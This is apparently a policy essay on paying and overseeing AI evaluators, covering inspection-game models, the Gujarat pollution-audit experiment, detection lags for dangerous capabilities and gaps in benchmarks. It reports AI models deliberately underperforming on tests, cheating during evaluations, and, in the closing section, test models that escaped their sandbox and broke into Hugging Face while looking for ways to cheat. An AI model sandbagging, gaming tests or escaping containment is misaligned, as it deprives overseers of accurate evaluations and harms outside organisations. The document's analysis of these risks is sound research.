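If the payment is 1.2 times the cost of accuracy, the government has to discover at least 83% of the evaluator's misses. If it retested one evaluation in four and its own testers caught 60% of violations, it would discover only 15% of misses (d = 0.15), and the payment would have to exceed 6.7 times the cost of accuracy. A government can therefore employ fewer testers than it would need to evaluate every company itself, but it has to pay higher fees if those testers are few or unskilled.

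The regulator could instead fine evaluators that fail to detect an unsafe company, or revoke their licences, so that they lose more than the payment. But even good evaluators will miss some unsafe companies. An evaluator that detects 60% of them will miss at least one out of two 64% of the time. Bova et al. doubt that many firms would enter a business in which one failure could ruin them.

Medical device regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States run a joint programme in which manufacturers hire a private auditor from an approved list and the regulators audit the auditors, partly by observing them at work. Participation grew from 222 manufacturers in January 2017 to 2,711 in August 2018. Clark and Hadfield thought the programme promising but too recent to judge. Observing an audit shows whether the auditor followed the procedure, but it is less likely to reveal a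 danger that the procedure would miss. This is a larger worry with a new AI model than with a familiar device.

In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026), the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that this need for public expertise undermines the case for private evaluators, because a government able to second-guess their technical judgements would have much less reason to outsource the work. The objection is strong if officials would have to repeat every evaluation, but weaker if they only need to retest a sample.

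Weil would instead require AI developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer that overlooks unsafe practice pays for the damage, so it has a reason to hire good evaluators, and the government only has to set the minimum cover and check that insurers are solvent. This resembles a vigilant incentive, except that harm reveals the evaluator's mistakes instead of an inspector doing so. Insurance suits harms that happen fairly often. If an unsafe practice has a one in a hundred chance of causing a disaster, an insurer that overlooks it will usually pay nothing, and if the disaster is large enough, the insurer will go bankrupt before paying in full. Weil accepts this, and wants public oversight and shared liability among developers for the most extreme risks.

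Another gap in the model is that it assigns evaluators to companies, whereas Clark and Hadfield let companies choose. A company that wants to cut corners would choose a poor evaluator, and Bova et al. expect companies to pay more to evaluators they think will be favourable. The problem is serious because, in the race example, a company with a safe rival gains 11 by developing unsafely without being caught, while the evaluator risks a payment of only 1.2, so the company could compensate the evaluator several times over and still profit.

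A government could prevent some of this by no longer letting companies choose and pay their own evaluators. A field experiment in Gujarat tested this arrangement on pollution auditors. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a common fund that would select and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million at the spending levels the plan assumes, which is similar to what large American companies pay for financial audits. Such a fund makes evaluators less dependent on the companies they assess, but whoever runs it still has to find out which evaluators are good.

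### When nobody commits in advance

Vigilant pay works in the model because evaluators build their capacity first, and companies see it before they act. In the classical inspection game, the inspector decides whether to check and the company decides whether to violate, each without knowing the other's choice.

No fixed pair of choices is stable. If the company always complies, the inspector saves money by not checking. But if the inspector never checks, the company breaks the rules, which makes checking worthwhile again. In the only equilibrium, each side chooses at random, with probabilities that make the other's two options equally good.

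Suppose a violation gains the company 10, the penalty is 20 and a check always finds a violation. The company is indifferent between violating and complying when the inspector checks half the time. Suppose also that a check costs the inspector 1 and a catch earns it 5. The inspector is then indifferent about checking when the company violates one time in five. If the penalty doubles to 40, inspections fall to a quarter of the time, which is now enough to keep the company indifferent, but the company still violates one time in five.

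Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, derive the same result for a pair of AI models: a solver that may give persuasive wrong answers and an auditor that decides whether to investigate them. In their formula the solver's rate of good behaviour is

(reward for a catch − cost of an audit)/(reward for a catch + cost of a false alarm)

The rate doesn't depend on the solver's penalty. With a reward of 5, an audit cost of 1 and no charge for false alarms, it is 0.8, as in the example. Charging the auditor 1 for each false alarm lowers the rate to 0.67, because the auditor becomes more reluctant to investigate.

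The two models don't reach this balance by themselves, so Agarwal and colleagues adjusted the rewards repeatedly during training. In their programming experiments, this reduced false answers by up to 52%. *Alignment as Equilibrium Design* describes a similar arrangement, but with a small chance that someone checks whether the auditor missed something, which adds some reward for vigilance.

Bounties work in the inspection game. Raising the reward for a catch from 5 to 10 cuts violations from one in five to one in ten, and inspectors always have some violations to catch because companies never become perfectly safe. The right way to pay an evaluator therefore depends on what companies can observe. A bounty is a bad way to pay for experts and computing power, because companies can see whether the evaluator has them. But companies may not know which training run or set of records the evaluator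 will examine next, and a modest bounty might encourage effort in those examinations if the government can guard against invented violations.

A regulator can also avoid the inspection game by committing in advance to an inspection rate. In the example, if the law required it to inspect slightly more than half the time, the company would always comply. The legislature would then have to keep paying for inspections that find no violations, the same political difficulty that vigilant incentives face.

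### Models with users, journalists and AI players

In later models, the regulator is a player with interests of its own. It monitors and punishes, and it benefits when the public adopts AI, for example through taxes on sales. *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) adds journalists and other commentators, who can investigate developers or regulators and advise users whether to adopt a product.

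In the model, accurate reporting about developers removes the regulator's incentive to do its job. If the developer is safe, the regulator receives a payoff of 4 from adoption whether or not it does its job, and doing the job reduces that payoff by 0.5. If the developer is unsafe, users hear about it and stay away, so a diligent regulator has nothing to catch and still loses the 0.5. Developers nevertheless behave well, because they would otherwise lose their customers. This offers little reassurance about frontier AI, where, as Weil points out, much of the risk falls on people who are not customers.

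Reporting about regulators has the opposite effect, because users avoid AI when they learn that the regulator is lax. With a safe developer, a diligent regulator then earns 3.5 and a lax one earns nothing. This is close to a vigilant incentive, because the regulator gets its income unless somebody finds it neglecting its work. Good regulation was stable over a wide range of conditions, but it failed when regulating cost more than the regulator gained from adoption and even unsafe AI was of some use to users. These results depended on journalists being able to afford investigations. Investigating a regulator may well be cheaper than investigating a developer, since a reporter doesn't need access to any model to find out how many inspections the regulator carried out.

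Two of these studies also had language models play the parts. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-4o and Mistral Large, both now old models, the payoffs and had them play users, developers and regulators. GPT-4o's regulators tended to be strict more often when the reward for catching unsafe developers was higher and when more developers were unsafe, as one would expect of a bounty. But when users could base their trust on the regulator's reputation, GPT-4o's players became more trusting and compliant in single-round games, while Mistral Large's users stopped trusting and its developers became unsafe. In the game with journalists, regulators played by either model mostly neglected their work, even where theory predicted diligence. Because the results change so much with the choice of model, they are poor evidence about how real regulators would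 respond to pay.

*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models users who deal with the same developer repeatedly and can pay to check its behaviour. Some always check, some never do, and some cut back to occasional checks after several safe rounds in a row. The model has three lasting outcomes: unsafe AI that nobody adopts, unsafe AI that most people adopt, and safe AI that most people adopt. Only the last is desirable, and it requires both a penalty larger than the extra cost of safety and checks cheap enough for users to make at least occasionally.

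While developers are safe, users who never check do slightly better than those who do, because they avoid the cost of checking. Similarly, a poor evaluator out-earns a good one when every company is safe. If users who never check become common and the penalty is too small, developers profit by becoming unsafe again. Bashir and colleagues therefore want policymakers to keep the cost of checking low.

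## A field experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat

The arguments about evaluators' pay so far come mostly from theory and simulation. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested some of them on real auditors by changing how factories in Gujarat, a state in western India, obtained their pollution audits. At the same time, and partly in the same factories, they tested whether more frequent government inspections reduce pollution.

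### An audit market that produced false reports

The Gujarat Pollution Control Board regulates about 20,000 plants. In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, responding to a belief that inspections were failing, required plants with high pollution potential to submit an audit every year. Each plant in the study's category hired and paid a private audit firm. The firm had to visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the plant's wastewater and smoke, and report to the plant and the board.

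The system had safeguards against conflicts of interest. Auditors needed scientific qualifications and had to be recertified every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors whose reports were inaccurate. Brundage and colleagues propose similar safeguards for frontier AI, including public registers of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods before staff move between auditors and AI companies.

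The safeguards did not work in Gujarat. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit. A proper audit cost around 40,000 rupees for a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and hardly reviewed them.

To check the auditors' reports, the researchers sent staff from engineering colleges to repeat the measurements unannounced. For particles in boiler smoke, auditors reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit, but 59% exceeded it in the repeat measurements. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit (75% to 100% of it), compared with 19% of the repeat measurements. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant.

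### Four changes at once

The experiment covered all 473 plants that needed this kind of audit in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly placed 233 in a reformed system for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 in the old one.

The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant in the reformed system, so plants could not choose their own. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit. The engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew this rate but not which readings the colleges would check. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate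 quarter 35,000.

Like a vigilant incentive, this scheme cost auditors money when a check exposed a violation they had missed. Because it rewarded accuracy, they also had no reason to exaggerate pollution, which a bounty might encourage.

Duflo and colleagues expected the changes to work better together than separately. Without repeat measurements, an auditor could have kept the higher fee and also taken a bribe from the plant. A reputation for leniency would still have attracted customers if auditors had not been assigned at random.

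### The effect on auditors

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. The paper does not give detection rates, but its figures imply rough ones:

| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to repeat measurements | 56% | 62% |
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |
| Implied detection rate, at most | 35% | 86% |

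Under the old system, 44% of readings were above the limit, and auditors hid about two-thirds of these (29 percentage points). The detection rates are upper bounds because they assume auditors never reported a compliant reading as a violation. If auditors sometimes did, they must have missed more real violations to produce the same totals. Still, a change of this size would move an evaluator in the race model from below the break-even rate of 0.40, which applies when violators continue at half speed, to far above it.

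Nine audit firms worked in both systems in the first year, and fifteen did in the second. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself and found that it was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant in the reformed system. The improvement therefore did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. The same firms, with the same skills, reported differently depending on who had hired them and who was checking, which is strong evidence that an auditor's incentives affect its accuracy.

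It is less clear which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the reformed system received all of them. Auditors there reported higher pollution from the start, before their pay depended on accuracy. Reported pollution jumped again when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay had its own effect. But the bonus was probably too small to explain the whole change. Doing the work properly would have cost an auditor who had been inventing readings about 26,000 rupees more per audit, while the gap between the highest and lowest pay was only 17,500 rupees. Fear of losing future work may have made up the difference.

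*Outsider Oversight* (2022), a paper on AI auditing, cites the experiment as evidence that auditors are more accurate when paid from a common pool. It argues that companies should ideally neither select nor directly pay their auditors. The recommendation is sensible, but the experiment doesn't show that changing who pays would be enough, because the colleges also checked the auditors' work.

### The effect on plants

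About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution in both groups and found it was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average in the reformed system. A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary. For biochemical oxygen demand, which indicates how much oxygen a plant's waste will use up in a river, a fall of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre, more than the legal limit of 30. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

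The share of readings within the legal limit rose only 2.7 percentage points from 57%, an increase that could be due to chance. The plants that cut their pollution were mainly the dirtiest, and many of them remained above the limit.

The regulator's penalties probably explain why accurate audits changed behaviour mainly among the worst polluters. When its own inspectors found pollution of up to 1.5 times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities less than 10% of the time, compared with more than 70% when pollution was above ten times the limit. The reform raised the detection rate for all the plants, but the expected penalty was large only for the worst polluters.

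The evidence about pollution is weaker than the evidence about reporting. A few extremely dirty plants in the old system account for part of the difference, and capping the highest 1% of readings reduces the effect to 0.11 standard deviations, which is barely distinguishable from chance. Duflo and colleagues think the extreme readings are genuine because those plants had records of violations. They also warn that the effect might weaken after two years if the colleges began to collude with auditors.

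Around 30% of plants in each group submitted no audit in a typical year, although they legally risked closure. Under the old system, the dirtiest plants seem to have been especially likely to skip the audit. Better auditors don't help if a company can refuse an audit without consequences.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant, including pollution control equipment, and produced $7,300 in benefits from cleaner air and water. According to IGC's *Innovative regulations to reduce pollution*, the Gujarat regulator issued guidelines in January 2015 that introduced random assignment of auditors, ended negotiation over fees and added random checks of auditors' reports.

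India's 2025 national rules follow this example only in part. Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025) lists random assignment among their main features. But Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that companies may also hire auditors to check their own compliance, and that experts think the scheme's integrity will depend on the auditors' independence.

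### Why twice as many inspections did little

A regulator that distrusts private auditors might prefer to send its own inspectors more often. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) tested this on 960 plants, including the 473 in the audit experiment. Half continued with inspections as usual. Each plant in the other half was due one inspection in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter (J-PAL, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*). The regulator's own teams carried out the inspections but could not choose which plants received the extra ones.

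The number of inspections more than doubled, but the *Supplement to "The Value of Regulatory Discretion"* (2018) estimates that compliance rose only 3.7 percentage points from 61%, with a margin of error that includes zero. The extra inspections had no detectable effect on how many readings exceeded two, five or ten times the limit. Letters reminding plants of their obligations had no significant effect either.

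The officials who decided on penalties did not know which plants were receiving extra inspections, and they responded to similar findings in similar ways. Officials ignoring the extra visits therefore can't explain the weak result.

Duflo and colleagues blame the poor targeting of the random inspections. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, half of them received less than one inspection a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest could receive ten. The random inspections found fewer extreme violators, the only plants likely to face severe penalties. In simulations based on the experiment, inspections that the regulator assigned reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

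The regulator chose which plants to inspect well, despite having fairly little information. Among plants with the usual inspections, those polluting at five times the limit or more received only about 0.7 more visits a year than compliant plants. The simulations suggest that a regulator with poor information should concentrate on the few plants that look worst, while one with better information can spread its visits more widely. They also suggest that better monitoring would reduce emissions. Honest audits could supply some of the information the regulator lacks, so they may also make inspections more useful.

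The result also qualifies the inspection game's prediction that a company always complies once inspections are frequent enough. That prediction assumes that every inspection detects any violation and that every violation brings the same penalty. In Gujarat, most violations brought only a mild response, so more visits gave most plants little reason to change. Similarly, a regulator of frontier AI could double its evaluations and deter little if it examined the wrong models or records, or did not act on what it found.

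Random checks can still be useful. The reform that made auditors more honest included random repeat measurements, which had a different purpose. They tested reports that auditors had already submitted, and an auditor could not know which readings were safe to invent.

### How far the results apply to AI

Gujarat's auditors could measure pollution but often had no reason to do it honestly, so new incentives improved their reports quickly. An honest AI evaluator may still miss a dangerous capability because nobody knows which test would reveal it. The experiment is therefore better evidence about auditing a company's procedures, such as whether it ran the tests it promised, than about testing what a model can do.

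Pollution auditors also use standard instruments and compare their readings with a numerical legal limit. If an auditor's readings were consistently far below the repeat measurements, the auditor was probably at fault. But two competent AI evaluators can disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate without either being careless. Paying them to agree with a checker might then teach them to predict the checker's opinion. Rechecking is easier for AI in one respect, because a checker can retest a saved copy of a model under the same conditions, while a plant's emissions vary from day to day.

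Pollution audits are also much cheaper to check than AI evaluations. Collecting and analysing the samples for an audit cost around $400, whereas repeating an evaluation of a frontier model takes scarce experts, computing power and the company's cooperation. Random checks are also less effective for AI because there are fewer evaluations. If a regulator checks each result with a probability of 20%, an auditor who falsifies ten pollution readings has about a 90% chance of having at least one of them checked, compared with about 50% for an evaluator who falsifies three AI evaluations.

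Random assignment requires a pool of auditors. Gujarat had 42 active audit firms in the first year of the experiment and 34 in the second. In AI, Brundage and colleagues point out that many experts hold shares in frontier companies, and that excluding all of them could leave too few qualified auditors. Auditors may also need a long time to understand a complicated company, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year in such cases. However, *Outsider Oversight* cites an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits which found that auditors were more lenient at places they had inspected before.

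The largest difference between these plants and frontier AI companies may be their wealth. Each plant in the audit experiment had less than about $2 million of capital, and the regulator had cut off utilities to roughly one in ten of them in the year before the experiment. A government would find it much harder to shut down a frontier AI company, which could also offer an auditor future work worth far more than any accuracy bonus. Laws that let AI developers choose their auditors leave this temptation in place. Duflo and colleagues think that auditors in a concentrated market may have more reason to protect their reputations, even when the companies they audit hire them. But the researchers add that recent American history shows this is not enough without regulatory oversight.

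## How gaps in testing delay the detection of dangerous capabilities

Better incentives like those in Gujarat can't help an AI evaluator detect a danger it has no test for. Some safety rules take effect only when an AI system reaches a certain capability, so if nobody notices that it has, nobody can hold the company to the precautions. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, model how much a set of tests can reveal and how late it may do so. The same researchers' model of two racing companies took the evaluator's detection rate as given.

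### What a set of tests can reveal

The model puts all danger on one scale, here from 0 to 10. AI systems move up the scale as they improve, but evaluators can't see a system's true level and can only run tests for danger at particular levels. A test can detect danger only at a level the system has already reached, and even then it may miss it.

Evaluators estimate a system's level of danger as the highest level that any test detects. The system is at least that dangerous and may be more so.

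How far the estimate falls short depends on test sensitivity, r, which measures how densely the tests cover each level. When a system has just moved up one whole level, the chance that at least one test registers the move is 86% if r at that level is 2, 39% if it is 0.5, and about 10% if it is 0.1.

To find the chance that the estimate is no higher than some level y, divide the scale between y and the true level into thin slices. In a slice of width w, the tests register nothing with a probability of about 1 − r × w. The estimate stays at or below y only if this happens in every slice, so we multiply the probabilities together. As the slices get thinner, the product approaches

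F(y) = exp(−A)

where A is the area under the sensitivity curve between y and the true level (the integral of r). If the sensitivity is the same everywhere, A is just the sensitivity times the distance between the two levels.

Three measures of a testing programme follow from the formula:

- Bias is the average estimate minus the true level. It is negative here, although the paper calls it positive, so the figures below give the size of the underestimate. With a constant sensitivity r, it soon settles at about 1/r.
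- The miss rate is the chance that no test has registered the crossing of a danger threshold by the time systems reach the top of the scale.
- Lag is how far systems move past the threshold before a test registers the crossing, averaged over the cases in which one does.

We can convert a lag measured in levels of danger into time if we know how fast AI is progressing. If danger rises by one level a year, a lag of 1.5 levels is eighteen months. If progress is twice as fast, the same lag is nine months, but systems are just as dangerous by the time anyone notices.

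### What happens when testing thins out

Bova and colleagues set the threshold at 5 and compare two testing programmes, whose results imply sensitivities of 2 and 0.5. When testing is equally dense at every level, even the weaker programme does fairly well, with a miss rate of exp(−0.5 × 5), or 0.08.

Now suppose that evaluators lack the resources to build tests for the higher levels, and sensitivity falls to 0.1 above level 6. The weaker programme still has one level of reasonable testing after the threshold, followed by four levels of very thin testing. Its miss rate becomes

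exp(−0.5 × 1 − 0.1 × 4) = exp(−0.9) = 0.41

The stronger programme misses the crossing only 9% of the time, because the single level between 5 and 6 gives it a good chance of detecting it. That advantage disappears if the threshold lies beyond the well-tested range, where Bova and colleagues report that both programmes miss the crossing more than 80% of the time. This result is consistent with a threshold of 8.

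| Testing | Programme | Miss rate | Average lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | stronger | under 0.01% | 0.5 |
| Steady | weaker | 8% | 1.5 |
| Thin above level 6 | stronger | 9% | just under 0.5 |
| Thin above level 6 | weaker | 41% | 1.3 |
| Thin above level 6, threshold at 8 | either | 82% | about 1 |

The weaker programme's average detection lag gets shorter as its testing gets worse, because the average includes only the threshold crossings that a test eventually detects, and most of those that would have been detected late are now missed entirely. A regulator that judged its evaluators by how quickly they had raised past alarms could therefore be badly misled.

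Thin testing also makes progress seem to slow. As systems move from level 6 to level 10, the stronger programme's average estimate rises only from 5.5 to 6.4. An observer who didn't know how thin the testing was might conclude that AI had almost stopped becoming more dangerous.

If testing is instead thin up to level 6 and dense above it, the average estimate is only about 1 when systems reach the threshold. In the stronger programme, it then jumps from 1.5 to 6 as systems advance from level 6 to level 7. The evaluators find the danger, but the government has had almost no warning and may have no plan for dealing with it.

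### Dividing a testing budget

These examples show why funding tests at different levels involves a trade-off. Tests just below the systems' current level keep the estimate accurate. Only tests above the threshold reduce the miss rate, and those just above it shorten the lag the most.

Suppose evaluators can afford a sensitivity of 0.5 across the whole scale, and tests cost the same at every level. They could also concentrate the same money in one part of the scale. The formula gives these results for a threshold of 5:

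| Where the money goes | Underestimate at the threshold | Miss rate | Average lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly across the scale | 1.8 | 8% | 1.5 |
| Only below the threshold | 1.0 | 100% | no detection |
| Only above the threshold | 5.0 | under 1% | 1.0 |
| Half below, half in the first level above | 1.8 | 8% | 0.3 |

The third option looks best if the only aim is to detect when systems cross the threshold, but its estimate stays at zero until they have crossed it. The fourth option gives the earliest warning but has no tests above level 6.

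Bova and colleagues recommend dividing each period's testing budget between tests near the current frontier and tests for more severe dangers. If evaluators fund only the first kind, they have to guess where the frontier will be next from earlier estimates that were too low. Their errors build up, leaving them unprepared for a sudden rise in danger. If they fund only tests at a distant threshold, they see no trend towards it, and a government might take the lack of bad news as a reason to cut the testing budget. If the government set the threshold too high, harm could also occur before capabilities reached the level the tests were designed to detect.

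*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) similarly recommends testing both at the level where a capability becomes dangerous and within some margin of it, so that evaluators can see when a model is approaching the danger level. One threshold it suggests for cyberattacks is whether a model can write malicious code and move through a network undetected by standard security software.

Testing costs more when evaluators start late, because they have to build the same tests in less time. They also know less about how fast danger is rising, so they are more likely to build the wrong tests. Bova and colleagues suggest that governments consider making developers scale up in smaller steps, to gain time for testing, when past tests have repeatedly underestimated new systems and the threshold is close.

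Competition between developers can make testing less accurate over time. In one simulation, developers fund many new tests at first, then cut back as the rewards for speed grow. The early tests keep the estimate of capabilities accurate for a while, but systems outgrow them and a large underestimate appears just past the threshold. A record of accurate testing is therefore weak evidence that the next system's tests will be accurate, unless someone is still funding harder tests.

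### What the model leaves out

The model doesn't include false positives, but real tests sometimes register a capability that isn't there. The estimate is the highest level registered, so a single false positive near the top of the scale would raise it as much as a real discovery. Evaluators would need to confirm surprising results before acting on them, which would add to the lag.

A single scale also hides the differences between kinds of danger. A system may be very good at cyberattacks and poor at biology, so a regulator needs tests for each. Dangers can also combine. A system that can plan over long periods, deceive its overseers and cooperate with other systems may be much more dangerous than one with any of these abilities alone.

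The most serious omission is probably that systems may underperform on purpose when tested. The formula multiplies probabilities because it treats each test as an independent chance to detect the danger, but deliberate underperformance would defeat many tests at once. If there were a 10% chance that a system was hiding a capability from every test, the miss rate could not fall below 10%, however many tests evaluators added.

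Evaluators do check whether models deliberately underperform on tests. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, used AI to review the reasoning that OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote out during tests (*Progress Report June-August 2025*, 2025). It judged deliberate underperformance unlikely, but the review caught many cases of cheating. Anthropic had a model check a sample of 1,000 test transcripts from Claude Opus 4.6 and its earlier versions. The blogger thezvi objects in *Claude Opus 4.6* that such checks rely on a model revealing its intentions in its visible reasoning. That objection has grown stronger in 2026, as models have become harder to monitor.

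The model may also be too pessimistic in assuming that a test that misses a danger in one system will keep missing it in later ones. In its simulations, therefore, only new tests, or tests for levels that systems have just reached, provide information. In practice, a more capable system may pass a test that its predecessor failed by making mistakes in carrying out the task, so rerunning old tests could reveal some dangers that were missed earlier.

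Nobody has measured the sensitivity of real tests. Bova and colleagues looked at published evaluations by METR and by Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, and concluded that pass rates on groups of tasks don't give the inputs for their formula. The miss rates in the examples are therefore only illustrative. The more reliable lesson is that coverage above the threshold matters, and we can check where real tests lack it.

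### Where real tests are missing or worn out

Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, checked how well public benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, cover the capabilities and tendencies listed in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. They used a language model to sort 194,955 questions from six well-known benchmarks into these categories, after checking its judgement against experts' labels for 597 of the questions.

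| What the question tests | Number of questions |
|---|---|
| Tendency to state falsehoods | 104,640 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear capabilities | 17 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Copying or improving itself | 0 |
| Automated AI research | 0 |

The first figure makes the benchmarks look better than they are, since most of those questions are ordinary exam questions on which any wrong answer counts as a falsehood. The zeros don't show that nobody tests for loss of control, because Prandi and colleagues left out confidential evaluations by organisations such as METR and Apollo Research. They also left out coding benchmarks, which have some bearing on AI research, and a biosecurity test that their own survey found OpenAI and Anthropic using. Their result is best read as a warning to regulators that a developer can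 report excellent scores on the usual public benchmarks without testing for the most severe dangers.

Specialised tests for dangerous capabilities exist, but it is often unclear what they prove. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could lead to loss of control, such as deception and self-preservation. Three of the researchers separately rated whether each study measured what it set out to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its findings would hold outside the laboratory. No study scored well on the last question. Of the two studies on whether models can copy themselves, one found weak evidence that they can and the other found weak evidence that they can't.

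More careful work can't close all of these gaps. Nobody can responsibly release a model to see whether it would spread across the internet, so Uuk and colleagues think strong evidence about the worst dangers may be unobtainable. Their review covers models available up to mid-2025, which shows how far such evidence can lag behind the most advanced models.

Tests also become less informative as models improve. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had scored about 100% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, and had "saturated all of our current cyber evaluations", so the company could no longer use them to track progress. In the terms of Bova and colleagues' model, sensitivity is close to zero above the hardest test, and the estimate stays the same however capable the next model becomes.

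METR had the same problem with its measure of autonomy, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model can complete half the time. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even its expanded set of tasks as nearly used up. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, and *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that the estimate for the model ran from 5 to 66 hours, with no firm upper limit. METR has since built harder tasks, on which public models reached up to 27 hours by November 2026. But the title of METR's report on those results still describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

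Once a test is public, developers can also train for it. Evaluators can withhold the questions, but this may make some scores a worse guide to how well a product meets customers' needs. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market with six AI developers, thirteen benchmarks and customers with different needs. It measured the gap between a product's benchmark score and how well the product satisfied the customers whose needs the benchmark most closely matched. Making all the benchmarks private narrowed the gap on ten benchmarks and widened it on three. The gap widened on the same three in all ten runs in which language models made the developers' decisions.

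The gaps widened because the private questions tested a slightly different mix of skills than the public ones. The clinical benchmark, for example, mainly tested medical knowledge, but its private version gave more weight to reasoning, in which developers had invested heavily. Scores rose although the products were no more useful. When the private questions measured exactly the same mix as the public ones, no benchmark got consistently worse.

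Dave and colleagues assumed the change in mix in their simulation and haven't tested whether it occurs in real private benchmarks. They also studied customer satisfaction, whereas a developer may prefer a low score on a test for dangerous capabilities. Keeping the questions on such tests secret is probably still worthwhile, because a company could otherwise train its model to refuse the known questions without removing the capability. But an evaluator that withholds questions should check that they measure the same thing as the ones it publishes.

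### Concluding that a capability is absent

A lower bound can show that a system is dangerous, but companies and regulators usually want to know that it isn't. A clean result is better evidence of this when the tests are more sensitive. Suppose a regulator thinks it equally likely that a new system is at level 7 or below the threshold of 5, and the tests register nothing above the threshold. If the tests have a sensitivity of 2, the chance that the system is at level 7 falls from 50% to about 2%. With a sensitivity of 0.5 it falls to 27%, and with 0.1 only to 45%.

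According to *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), evaluators who treat a clean result as evidence of safety must assume that they have thought of every important way the system could do harm. They must also assume that any system capable of the real harm could do the test tasks, since otherwise a dangerous system might fail them. Finally, they must assume that they have drawn out the system's full ability, for instance by giving it good tools and testing a version that hasn't been trained to refuse.

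To rule out danger in future systems, evaluators must also assume that warning signs will appear early enough for someone to act. This assumption could fail if two capabilities emerge together, or if a small increase in scale brings a large jump in capability. No method exists for predicting how much time will pass between the first warning signs and the dangerous capability.

Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify the assumptions about current systems when the danger is human misuse. Evaluators can consult experts who understand what criminals would try, and can have better access to the system than criminals do. The standard is much higher for systems acting on their own, because they may find methods that no human has considered or deliberately perform badly in tests.

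One proposal is for regulators to make developers publish and justify the assumptions behind their tests, have outside experts review the answers, and stop development if the justification is inadequate. Publication seems useful even if regulators never stop development, since it would show them where the tests are weakest. The stopping rule is far more demanding. Some of the assumptions can't currently be justified for autonomous systems, so a strict regulator might have to halt frontier development altogether. Whether that would be overregulation depends on how likely and how severe the undetected dangers are, which the tests fail to establish.

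One of Anthropic's thresholds for Claude Opus 4.6 was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. The model's test scores were roughly at the level where Anthropic could no longer easily rule this out, so the company relied mainly on staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees. It concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk was very low but finds that Anthropic's evidence did not adequately show this. In Anthropic's employee survey, the lowest estimate available on the main question was a less than 50% chance that the model would meet the threshold within three months, so someone who thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was zero. Five employees at first gave other answers,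 and Anthropic followed up with them individually, which METR warns could have biased the result. METR was persuaded largely by evidence that emerged after the release, including its own tests and months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated a field of research. Such evidence comes too late to inform the decision to release a model.

A later case may be an example of delayed detection. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic wrote in August 2026 that it didn't believe its models had sped up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. METR then examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that by October its AI was improving about twice as fast as a year earlier (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). The models may have reached the two-years-in-one threshold before August without Anthropic recognising it, between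 August and October, or not at all if the true figure is near the bottom of the range.

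## Who noticed when AI agents broke into outside systems in 2026

In 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers with little human direction) got into outside organisations' systems while OpenAI and Anthropic were testing or using the agents. Break-ins like these should be easier to detect than a dangerous capability that a test missed, because they leave records with both the AI company and the organisation broken into, while a missed capability leaves no sign. The dates when people found out give a rough idea of who currently detects unsafe practice.

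### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that it never meant to release. It had turned off some safeguards to see the models' full ability, and relied on an isolated test environment to contain them. The models escaped and, while looking for ways to cheat on the test, broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets.

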